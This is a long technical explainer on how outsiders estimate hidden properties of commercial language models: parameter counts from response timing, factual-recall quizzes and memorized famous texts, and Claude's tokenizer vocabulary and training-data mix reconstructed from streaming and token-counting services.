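The team ran each model on a single GPU and timed one request at a time. A commercial server processes many customers' requests together, so a request may wait in a queue or share the hardware with others. NightVision subtracts the delay for a one-token prompt, which removes fixed overhead, and averages out random delays over many trials. Averaging does not remove systematic differences, such as those that arise when a server splits long prompts across more chips than short ones.

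β depends on the hardware. The team calibrated the method on one type of Nvidia GPU and applied it to another, and the mean error stayed at about 50%, but the team did this using a set of other models running on the second type. An outsider would therefore need several models on the company's own servers and an estimate of each one's width. Speed can also vary for a single model. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra at standard speed and in Fast and Ultrafast modes, according to *Using GPT-6*, its guide for programmers.

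Caching could distort the timing even more. Many servers save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. NightVision makes its timing prompts by repeating a fixed passage, so a long prompt starts with the whole text of a shorter one. A server with a cache could therefore skip most of the work the method is meant to measure. OpenAI caches prompts automatically unless the customer chooses otherwise, but it reports how many tokens came from the cache. An outsider could use that count to detect caching, then avoid it by beginning each prompt with fresh random text.

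OpenAI's safety checks on GPT-5.6 can also pause a reply for several seconds. The pause comes after the model has started writing, so it should delay the first token less than later ones.

Hidden reasoning is the most serious obstacle, because it comes between the prompt and the first visible token. If prefill takes one second and the model then writes 1,000 hidden tokens at 100 per second, the customer waits 11 seconds, only one of which is prefill. The customer can see the number of hidden tokens and subtract an estimate of the time they took, but a 10% error in that estimate would be one second, as long as prefill itself.

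Reasoning also interferes with the first stage because each visible token follows a different hidden reasoning text, so repeated samples from one prompt no longer measure the same internal vector. Ellis and colleagues switched reasoning off for the Qwen models that allowed it.

The log-probabilities of a commercial model are also less stable than those of a model on a private GPU. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated around an average. They attribute such noise to other requests the server handles at the same time and to differences between machines. Extra noise would blur a spectrum that already has no sharp drop, although an outsider could reduce it by averaging the values of tokens that appear more than once.

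Companies also change their models without notice. Chauvin's team checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. A change partway through billions of queries would mix outputs from two models in one table.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that developers must protect response times as well as logits, but they do not propose how. A developer could delay every reply to fit a fixed schedule, but this would slow service for all customers.

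### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report

NightVision's first stage needs log-probabilities, and by late 2026 the leading companies had removed them from many of their models.

| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Google's Gemini 3 series | No |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 series | Users' reports conflict |
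| Anthropic's Claude models | No |

In its guide, OpenAI tells customers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so NightVision's first stage cannot work on them. Customers can switch reasoning off for the other three models in the guide.

Some of OpenAI's earlier models gave exactly the access that NightVision assumes. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer who had switched reasoning off got the chosen token's log-probability from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Another user thought that OpenAI had previously fixed the top-p setting at 0.98, which stops the model from writing its least likely tokens, those that together hold 2% of the probability. If so, those tokens could never enter NightVision's table, however many samples an outsider drew.

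Google reversed its policy on log-probabilities within about a year. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's cloud customers could now see log-probabilities for the chosen token and its main alternatives. Google Cloud's documentation page *Content generation parameters* still had a section on them in December 2025, but Google Cloud had dropped it by July 2026. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug, and was told that the system was working as intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but users in an earlier thread had reported losing them for Gemini 2.5 as well.

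Anthropic lets users reach its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. Its guide, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the log-probability settings as "ignored". The service also caps the temperature at 1, while NightVision uses 2.

Elsewhere, log-probabilities remain fairly common. Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 services through OpenRouter in 2025, and 164 (23%) returned between five and 20 log-probabilities per token. These services included all of xAI's available models, the GPT-4.1 series and many open models.

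An outsider without access to log-probabilities could estimate a token's probability by counting how often the model writes it. For a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, getting the error down to about 1% takes 10,000 appearances, or a billion samples per prompt, compared with a million in NightVision's largest runs.

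## Estimating parameter counts from what a model remembers

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to estimate models' sizes from their text output alone, which is available even when an interface reports no log-probabilities. Li put 1,400 factual questions to 188 models and estimated each undisclosed parameter count from the model's score. The estimate that drew the most attention was 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In May 2026, two outside researchers reran the analysis, corrected two problems and got 1.5 trillion.

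### Why facts take up room

A model can solve a sum it has never seen, but to know the year a particular university opened, it must have stored that year during training. Li estimates that a founding year contains about 9 bits of information, because there are roughly 500 plausible years and 2^9 is 512. Better training methods can make a small model reason like a larger one, but they cannot reduce the amount of information it must store for each founding year.

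*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2025) measured how much knowledge a model can store. Using controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of the United States, it found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter was stored in only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 220 million founding years if it stored nothing else. Bojie Li also cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, so the limit is uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

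The limit gives only a minimum size. A model must be large enough to hold the facts it stores, but a large model may store few facts and use the rest of its capacity for other things. Estimating a model's actual size from a quiz therefore requires assuming that models of the same size use about the same share of their capacity for the kind of facts in the quiz.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer partial support for this assumption. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and an automated system checked the details of each reference. For 16 dense models from four families, they fitted the formula

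quality = σ(α × log P + β × log S + γ)

where P is the parameter count, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across all 16 models, and 74% to 94% within a single family, although each family had only three to six models. The looser relationship is the more relevant one for a secret model, because its closest relatives are usually secret too.

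### Fourteen hundred questions

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models that ranged from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question is in tier 3, for instance, if the third reference model answered it correctly and the second did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. Examples include what the capital of Norway is (tier 1), when Hunan Normal University opened (tier 3), and what the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into (tier 7).

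GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all of them easy, since a model cannot write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Most of the harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists' publications. The questions about scientists require the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so a model cannot get full marks by guessing a popular field.

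In the original version of the paper, a correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. An answer that named a scientist's field but nothing else scored 0.5. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers. A model's overall accuracy was the average of its seven tier scores.

The quiz is far cheaper to run than NightVision, which needed billions of queries. If each question and answer together came to 100 tokens, the quiz would cost $1.40 at $10 per million tokens, although hidden reasoning would add to that. Li thinks 200 questions, mostly from tier 3, would give most of the same information. An evaluator could easily include that many in an ordinary test of general knowledge.

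### From a score to a size

Li calibrated the quiz on 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tier's score rises along an S-curve at a different range of sizes. Tier 1 levels off at about 70 billion parameters, and tier 3 at about 1.2 trillion. The average of these staggered curves is close to a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy = 0.147 × log10(size in billions) + 0.132

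A tenfold increase in size therefore adds 14.7 percentage points. To test the line, Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.59, and 88% of estimates were within a factor of three of the actual size.

Turning the formula round gives the size of a secret model:

size in billions = 10^[(accuracy − 0.132) / 0.147]

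GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.993, and 10^3.993 is about 9,800, so the estimate is 9,800 billion parameters, or 9.8 trillion. The paper reports 9.7 trillion, a difference due to rounding, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

Because the score is in the exponent, small changes in it have a large effect on the estimated parameter count. One extra percentage point multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.01/0.147), or 1.17. A model gains that point by answering 14 more questions correctly instead of saying "I don't know". Ten extra points would multiply the estimate by almost five.

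The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also far outside the calibration range. The largest open model had 1.6 trillion parameters, a sixth of that estimate, and hardly any others had reached a trillion.

### The check and Li's reply

The two outside researchers found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, although according to the paper they counted in full. For example, a small model that attempts every question in tier 6 and gets 10 right and 190 wrong should score −0.9 for that tier, but the code gave it 0. Small models are more likely than large ones to answer wrongly instead of declining to answer, so the change raised their averages most and flattened the calibration line. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

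They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, most of them about scientists who share a name with someone else. They had no automatic way to find other kinds of ambiguity. One remaining question was when Oxford University began, which could mean when teaching started there, by 1096 at the latest, or when it received its royal charter, in 1248.

With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, a 32-fold range. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well than the original. The researchers presented the 1.5 trillion figure only as evidence that the estimate depends heavily on how one scores the quiz, not as the model's true size.

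Li accepted the criticism. He replied that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted them. He then listed the results for different penalties, with and without the floor at zero, and with all the open models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. He conceded that he should have reported a range, and that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

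Which scoring rule fits best depends on which open models are included, and the estimate can change with it. In Li's list, the rule that best fit all the open models put GPT-5.5 at 8.3 trillion parameters, while the rule that best fit the mixture-of-experts models put it at 4.2 trillion.

### The revised estimates

Li has since revised the paper. Wrong answers now score 0, the same as "I don't know", so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. He also cleaned up the questions and refitted the line to 93 open models, which gave a slope of 0.159 and an intercept of 0.242. GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion.

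| Model | True size | Original paper | Outside check | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 9 billion | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion | 83 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion | 642 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 424 billion | 760 billion | 793 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
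| GPT-5.5 | Secret | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

The method is least stable at the sizes where outsiders most want to use it. The three versions differ by little more than a factor of two for the models up to 671 billion parameters. They differ by more than a factor of four for Kimi K2.5, which was also one of the six reference models, and by more than a factor of six for GPT-5.5.

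Dropping the penalty for wrong answers also introduces a new bias, because guessing can now only raise a model's score. Under the revised scoring, the estimates are 538 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1. With a penalty of 2 for each wrong answer, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion and the one for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion, which reverses their order.

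Tier 7, the hardest, looks especially unreliable. SmolLM2-360M, one of the smallest models tested, got 18% of the questions in that tier right, close to GPT-5.5's 20%. SmolLM2-360M did no better on the much easier tiers 3 and 4. A model that small is unlikely to have stored so many obscure facts, so lucky guesses or lenient marking probably account for much of its tier 7 score.

The typical error on open models may also understate the error on secret ones. In the original version, Li left out models that refused excessively or whose later training had damaged their recall, and an outsider cannot tell whether a secret model has either problem. The errors can be very large. Hermes 3 has 405 billion parameters, but its estimate is 22 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the revised method gives 181 billion with reasoning switched off and 2.2 trillion with it on.

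### What survived the check

Two of Li's other findings held up. First, the total parameter count of mixture-of-experts models explained 79% of the variation in their scores, while the count of parameters used per token explained 51% (67% and 41% in the revised paper). The outside researchers thought these percentages exaggerated the difference, because the typical error in estimated size was only 13% larger when they used the per-token count. Still, the result suggests that a quiz can provide some information about these models' total size, which timing-based estimates miss almost entirely.

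Recall at a given model size has also not improved over time. Some researchers have proposed a "densing law", under which the number of parameters needed for a given ability level halves about every three and a half months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.17 percentage points a month. Across 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026, Li found a change of −0.1 points a month (95% interval −0.31 to +0.08). The outside researchers repeated the test with controls for developer and model family, and the change always stayed within 0.4 points of zero.

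This means a line fitted to last year's open models should still work for estimating the size of a new model. Ordinary benchmarks lack this stability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores for models of the same size rose by about 2 points a month.

### Finishing famous sentences

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also tested what models remember but avoided obscure facts. Developers differ in how much obscure material they collect, but almost every large training set contains the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, usually many times over. Nikolić therefore gave models fragments of 37 famous texts and asked for the next word. Larger models tended to answer correctly more often.

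The fragments were between 4 and 24 words long, and Nikolić took 100 of each length from every text. He gave the model each fragment in five differently worded prompts and counted the answer as correct if any of the five replies contained the right word. Four obscure texts served as a baseline for how well a model predicts words it has not memorised. This took 123,000 queries per model and a few million tokens, many more than Li's quiz but still cheap.

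Each model ends up with a profile of 444 numbers, one for every combination of text, fragment length and way of counting (with or without the baseline subtracted). Nikolić used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce each profile to the single number, z, that best separates the models. A fit to 19 dense open models then gave

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62 × z)

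so each extra unit of z multiplies the estimated size by about 1.9. When Nikolić held out each of the 19 models in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

A second test estimates only which of two models is larger. For each text, it averages the difference between the two models' accuracies. If neither model had a real advantage, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. With five texts, all five would favour the first model by chance 1 time in 32, or about 3%. The actual test uses all 37 texts and accounts for the size of each difference. Among the 19 dense models, about 91% of its verdicts were correct, and it detected 87% of the pairs in which one model was larger.

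For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić gave only a lower bound, since they use just part of their memory for each word. The bound is the higher of two numbers: half of the formula's estimate, or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. By Nikolić's figures, all 16 bounds for open mixture-of-experts models were below the true sizes, but one is doubtful. Nikolić gives WizardLM-2 8x22B a bound of 151 billion parameters and lists its size as 176 billion, apparently by multiplying 8 by 22. But Microsoft built it on Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion, less than the bound. The other 15 bounds range from 11% to 60% of the true size, so no single multiplier can convert a bound into an estimate.

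### Two answers for the same closed models

Nikolić gave lower bounds on the parameter counts of 21 closed models. Li's revised formula produces very different figures when applied to the same models' scores with reasoning switched off.

| Closed model | Lower bound from Nikolić | Estimate from Li's revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 billion | 49 billion |
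| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 28 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 billion | 240 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12 billion | 340 billion |

Most rows are consistent, because a lower bound can be far below an estimate without contradicting it. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, Li's estimate is an eighth of Nikolić's minimum, and even the top of Li's 90% interval, about 157 billion parameters, is below that minimum.

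Nikolić noticed that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion and suggested that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger. The evidence for this is weak, because each bound is the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats. All three clearly beat Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, but not the next larger dense model. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro has the same bound despite having a trillion parameters, so the three OpenAI models could have very different sizes.

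Estimates for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo show how hard it is to combine methods. Finlayson's team guessed from the model's width that it used about 7 billion parameters for each token. Nikolić's lower bound is 9 billion, and Li's revised formula gives about 245 billion. All three figures could be right if the model is a mixture of experts, but the differences could also come from an error in any of them.

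### What could break the link between size and memory

Both methods assume that a model's answers show roughly how much it has stored, and that the amount it has stored reflects its size. Refusals undermine the first assumption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of tier 5 questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Li cannot show that Sonnet 4 had stored the answers, but its small estimated size probably has more to do with refusals than with capacity. The same effect appears in later models. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the refusal rate on tier 5 questions rose from about 16% to about 55%, and the size implied by Li's revised formula fell from 1.3 trillion parameters to about 235 billion.

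With reasoning on, a cautious model can give some answers it would otherwise withhold. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 rises from about 100 billion parameters with reasoning off to 840 billion with it on, though the weights are the same. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Nikolić's method is less affected because models rarely decline to finish a line of *Hamlet*, but it requires reasoning to be off, so it can't be used on models that always reason.

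Distillation could cause the opposite error, because a small model trained on a large one's answers might store enough facts to look large. If the capacity limit holds, the small model cannot store more than its parameters allow. The available examples fit this. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model is estimated at 119 billion parameters, compared with 113 billion for Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained in the same way is estimated at 16 billion. These are weak tests, however, because both distilled models had finished their main training before they were trained on R1's outputs.

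Training on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, could leave a model with fewer facts than its size would suggest. The evidence is mixed. Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained largely on synthetic text, has 15 billion parameters, and the method estimates 16 billion. The company's earlier phi-3-mini has 4 billion, and the method estimates 2 billion.

More drastic changes to the training data can remove the link between factual recall and model size completely. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text, so that they learn language but few facts about particular people or places. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% of the questions in LAMA, a standard test of factual recall, while the anonymised version answered 3.9%. An ordinary model with only 135 million parameters answered 12.5%, so ranking by recall would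 place the anonymised model below a model less than a tenth of its size. A company selling a general-purpose assistant has little reason to go that far, but it could decide that a model need not learn obscure facts it can look up. Li's test over time shows no sign of this among open models up to April 2026.

A developer could also hide a model's size by training it to decline obscure questions or to forget passages from famous books, which would make estimates of its size too low. Nikolić does not claim that the estimation method would withstand this. Such training would make the model less useful to customers, whereas removing log-probabilities affects only the few who use them. The developer could limit this training to the version it gives to evaluators, but they would then be testing a different model from the one the public gets.

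Making a model look too large is easier, since a model that can search the web can look up answers it doesn't remember. Li doubts that the models in his test were searching, because none got more than about 28% of the tier 7 questions right. Making the questions public creates a similar problem, because a later model may have seen the answers in training. An evaluator could avoid this by writing new questions from the same databases, which Li says would take a few hours of computing.

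## Reconstructing Claude's tokenizer and reading its vocabulary

A model's tokenizer also holds information about the model's training data, because developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from sample text that usually resembles that data. Anthropic published the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 but has not released the one for Claude 3 and later models. Outsiders have reconstructed it, first from how Claude's replies are streamed and later from token counts.

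### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models use a tokenizer trained by byte-pair encoding. The training program splits sample text into words and the words into characters (strictly, bytes). It then joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough.

Suppose the sample contains "the" five times, "that" three times, "then" twice and "at" once. The first three merges are:

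| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 10 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 7 | the |
| 3 | a + t | 4 | at |

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order, so "that" becomes "th" and "at", while "hat" becomes "h" and "at". The vocabulary shows which strings were common in the sample, and the merge order shows which were more common.

### Tokens from streamed replies

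Soon after Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, Rando and Tramèr's *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* described a simple way to see the model's tokens by asking it to repeat a text and watching the reply arrive. Anthropic's servers stream a reply while the model is still writing it, and at the time they sent one token per message.

To check whether the pieces were just whole words, the researchers had Claude repeat "asdfasdfasdf", which came back in small fragments. Limiting the reply to one token produced "as", and a limit of two produced "asdf". The number of pieces also matched the token count that Anthropic reported, apart from a constant difference of three.

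This method shows where Claude splits a text if the model copies the text correctly. But the user pays for every reply and finds only the tokens in the texts they try. A company could also block the method by sending several tokens per message. Rando and Tramèr did not think their tool exposed anything proprietary.

### Tokens from a counting service

Anthropic also runs a free service that counts the tokens in a text. In February 2026, a project called ctoc used it to recover much of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The project's technical report, *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter*, describes the method and several mistakes made along the way.

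The service adds a few tokens to every count for the frame around the message. It counts the letter "a" as 8 tokens, so the ctoc team assumed the frame was always 7 and subtracted that from every count. This was wrong for strings that begin with a digit, which come out one higher, and for strings that end in a line break, because the service removes the line break before counting. The first error hid 1,006 real tokens, nearly all of them three-digit numbers, and the second added 683 false ones.

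The team fixed both errors by putting each string between two section signs (§), which do not merge with their neighbours, and subtracting the count for the two signs alone. If the count were 9 for "§§" and 10 for "§916§", then "916" would be one token.

To find the tokens inside a longer string, the team cut it in two at each position and checked whether the token counts of the two parts added up to the count of the whole. In the toy tokenizer above, "that" is two tokens. Cutting it after the "h" gives "th" and "at", which are one token each, so the counts add up. Cutting it after the first "t" gives "t" and "hat", which total three tokens, so the cut must have split a token. Testing every position in a 20-character string takes 39 calls.

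Testing candidates from other companies' tokenizers was far more productive. OpenAI's published GPT-4 tokenizer supplied about 29,000 of ctoc's tokens, and other published tokenizers supplied several thousand more. In all, the team checked 276,640 candidates and confirmed 36,495 tokens. At the reported speed of five to seven checks a second, this would take 11 to 15 hours.

To estimate a token count without calling the service, ctoc reads through a text and takes the longest known token at each point. For one file that Anthropic counted as 2,331 tokens, it estimated 2,409. Measured against Anthropic's counts, its accuracy was about 96% on the project's own Python code and 99% on English prose. A similar project, *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0*, used about 485,000 probes, 75% more than ctoc, but confirmed only 5% more tokens, 38,360 in total.

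A later reconstruction, Sander Land's *ctok* (2026), is nearly exact. The version from November 2026 lists 48,813 pieces for Claude 3 through Opus 4.6. Land also worked out how Claude's tokenizer prepares text, including its separate markers for word boundaries and capital letters. These markers probably explain why ctoc overestimated the token counts of words in capitals, such as "STRATEGY".

*ctok* matched Anthropic's token count on all but one of 962,054 texts in 350 languages. Land had used those texts to find the pieces, so this is weak evidence of the tool's accuracy on new text, but its counts were also exact on 250 programming documents he had held back.

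### Estimating the mix of training data

*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals how much of each language or kind of text it was trained on. Each merge joined the most frequent pair of tokens at that step, which rules out any mix of data in which another pair would have been more frequent.

Suppose the training text was a mixture of English and computer code, and an outsider has counted three pairs in equal-sized samples of each:

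| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 20 | 5 |
| i + n | 16 | 4 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 25 |

If the tokenizer merged "t" and "h" first, that pair must have been at least as frequent as the semicolon pair. With a for the English share,

20a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 25(1 − a), so a ≥ 0.5

If it merged the semicolon pair next, ahead of "i" and "n",

25(1 − a) ≥ 16a + 4(1 − a), so a ≤ 0.57

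The conditions from two merges limit the English share to between 50% and 57%, and a real tokenizer provides thousands of such conditions. Some of them conflict because the outsider's samples never match the real training data exactly, so the team's program looks for the mix that violates the conditions least.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained themselves. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that sorts the vocabulary by category and one that measures how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category. The second needs only token counts. Converted into percentage points, the typical errors for mixtures of five categories were:

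| Mixture | Merge order | Vocabulary only | Token counts only | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages | 0.02 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Programming languages | 0.06 | 11 | 5 | 20 |
| Sources of English text | 1.3 | 15 | 14 | 20 |

These tests overstate the method's accuracy, because the team drew its samples from the same collections as the training data. When the tokenizers were trained on general web pages and the team's samples came from Wikipedia, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.01 to 1.7 points.

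The team then applied the method to published commercial tokenizers. It estimated that the data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English, which fits OpenAI's description of the data as English-only. The estimates were 63% code for GPT-3.5 and 39% text in languages other than English for GPT-4o. The estimate for the old Claude 1 and 2 tokenizer was 57.5% code, 38.8% English and 3.7% other languages.

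But a tokenizer's training data can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first LLaMA model, while the method estimated 23% for LLaMA's tokenizer. The team suspects that Meta trained the tokenizer on a mix with more books.

A newer method estimates how common each token was in a hidden collection of text. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, found that a token's frequency falls with its position in the vocabulary in much the same way across languages and subjects, so they could learn the pattern from known data and apply it to the hidden collection, with average errors as low as 3%. The method also depends on the vocabulary's order, because a token's position normally reflects when the training program created it.

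### Testing for a particular dataset

A company with a copyright claim might care less about the overall mix of training data than about whether its own website was in it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du et al., 2025) was the first paper to test this on tokenizers. Its method looks for strings that are common on one site and rare elsewhere.

Suppose a string needs 100 appearances in the tokenizer's training data to become a token. A username that appears 70 times on one forum and 40 times elsewhere will become a token only if the forum is in the data. A word with 50,000 appearances elsewhere will become a token either way, so it provides no evidence about whether the forum was included. OpenAI's tokenizers contain one such username, "davidjl", which belongs to a Reddit user.

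The team trained target tokenizers on a random half of 4,133 websites and tried to work out which sites were in that half. For comparison, it trained 96 "shadow" tokenizers on other random selections of the sites. Training these took a little over two hours for the largest vocabulary. For each site, the team then checked whether the target shared more distinctive tokens with the shadow tokenizers trained on that site than with the others.

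The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen site from the training data a higher score than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tong and colleagues reached 0.693 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 with 200,000. For the largest sites, those with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC at 200,000 tokens was 0.882. When they compared merge orders instead, the AUC was about 0.49.

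In October 2026, Jain, Upman and Gowda's *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* improved on this by measuring how much of a site's text is made up of tokens that few shadow tokenizers contain. Using at most 20 shadow tokenizers, the method reached an AUC of 0.750 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.875 with 200,000. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the sites outside the training data, it identified 37% of the sites in the training data with the largest vocabulary and 24% with the smallest, where the earlier method identified slightly more.

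They also tested randomising the order of merges as a defence, but it barely helped, as expected if the evidence comes from which rare tokens exist. Removing rare tokens worked better, but lowering the AUC to about 0.59 required deleting roughly 115,000 of them.

### What carries over to a recovered vocabulary

All these methods assume that the outsider can download the tokenizer. A vocabulary recovered from token counts lacks the merge order, so the accurate method for estimating the data mix does not work on it.

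Token counts don't reveal the order in which a tokenizer learned its merges. Suppose a tokenizer has the tokens "th" and "he" but not "the". It splits "the" into "th" and "e" if it learned "th" first, and into "t" and "he" otherwise. Both splits give a count of two, and ctoc's cutting test would accept either. Streamed replies would show the actual split, but this reveals the order only of merges that compete for the same letter. They would not directly show whether "th" came before the semicolon pair, the comparison that set the lower limit on the English share in the example.

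Claude's tokenizer may have no merge order to recover. *ctok* predicts counts by finding the split with the fewest tokens, and in more than two million stored measurements it never gave a lower count than Anthropic's. Byte-pair encoding does not always find the shortest split. For example, if its first merge joins the middle two letters of a four-letter word, it can end up with three tokens where cutting the word in half would give two. Because no such case appeared, the measurements suggest that Claude's tokenizer does not apply merges in order, although Anthropic may still have used merges to build the vocabulary.

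An outsider can use only the two simpler methods compared above, which have typical errors of 5 to 15 percentage points. That accuracy could be enough to notice that a company had greatly increased its share of code, but not to copy its recipe.

Membership tests do not require merge order, but they do require rare tokens, which ctoc's main source of candidates was poor at finding. About 93% of ctoc's tokens came from other published tokenizers, so they are mostly strings that were also common in other developers' data. Those tokenizers are unlikely to contain a token that exists only because of something unusual in Anthropic's data.

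Commercial vocabularies also differ a lot. Tong and colleagues compared the first 120,000 tokens of several, and the most similar pair, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, shared only about 67,000. Using one of these lists to recover the other would miss 44% of it. *ctok* drew on texts in hundreds of languages, which helps, but it would still miss any token that appears in none of those texts.

Someone testing for a particular dataset can get around this problem by taking the candidates from that dataset. To test for a forum, they could list its unusual usernames and phrases and use the counting service to check whether each one is a single token. This needs far fewer calls than recovering the whole vocabulary.

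The result would still be much less reliable than in the experiments. The shadow tokenizers have to follow the target's training procedure, which Anthropic has not published. Accuracy also falls as the vocabulary shrinks, and both vocabularies Land recovered for Claude are well below 80,000 tokens. Each website in the experiments made up about one two-thousandth of the training text on average, but a single site would usually be a much smaller part of a commercial collection and would push fewer strings over the threshold.

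### The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

It is much easier to detect that a tokenizer has changed than to recover its vocabulary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model's new tokenizer would produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, sent the model's system prompt to the counting service and got 7,335 tokens for Opus 4.7 and 5,039 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.46. For a 30-page PDF, the ratio was only 1.08. OpenRouter, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that token counts increased by 32% to 45% in its customers' traffic.

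An evaluator with early access could have made the same discovery by sending one paragraph to both models and comparing the input token counts. A different count would have suggested that Opus 4.7 came from a new training run, because a model learns a separate vector for every token in its vocabulary. This is why the Anthropic lesson *tokens and embeddings* describes a model as "locked to its tokenizer". The different count would be strong evidence of a new run but not proof, because a developer can adapt an existing model to a new vocabulary with further training. Token counts also don't show when the run took place, so outsiders have to estimate the date by testing the model's knowledge.

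With more work, the evaluator could have learned that the vocabulary had shrunk, though recovering the vocabulary before release could have taken hundreds of thousands of queries. *ctok* lists 15,283 pieces for Opus 4.7, less than a third as many as for its predecessors. The lower-case word "hello" was one token in the old vocabulary and is two in the new one. It isn't clear from the counts why Anthropic made the change.

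By Land's measurements, the later releases Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 have the same vocabulary as Opus 4.7 but add 6 tokens to each message instead of 11. Token counts for Opus 5.5 are two higher than for Opus 5. An evaluator could use such differences to tell versions apart, but they come from how the service formats messages and provide no information about training data.

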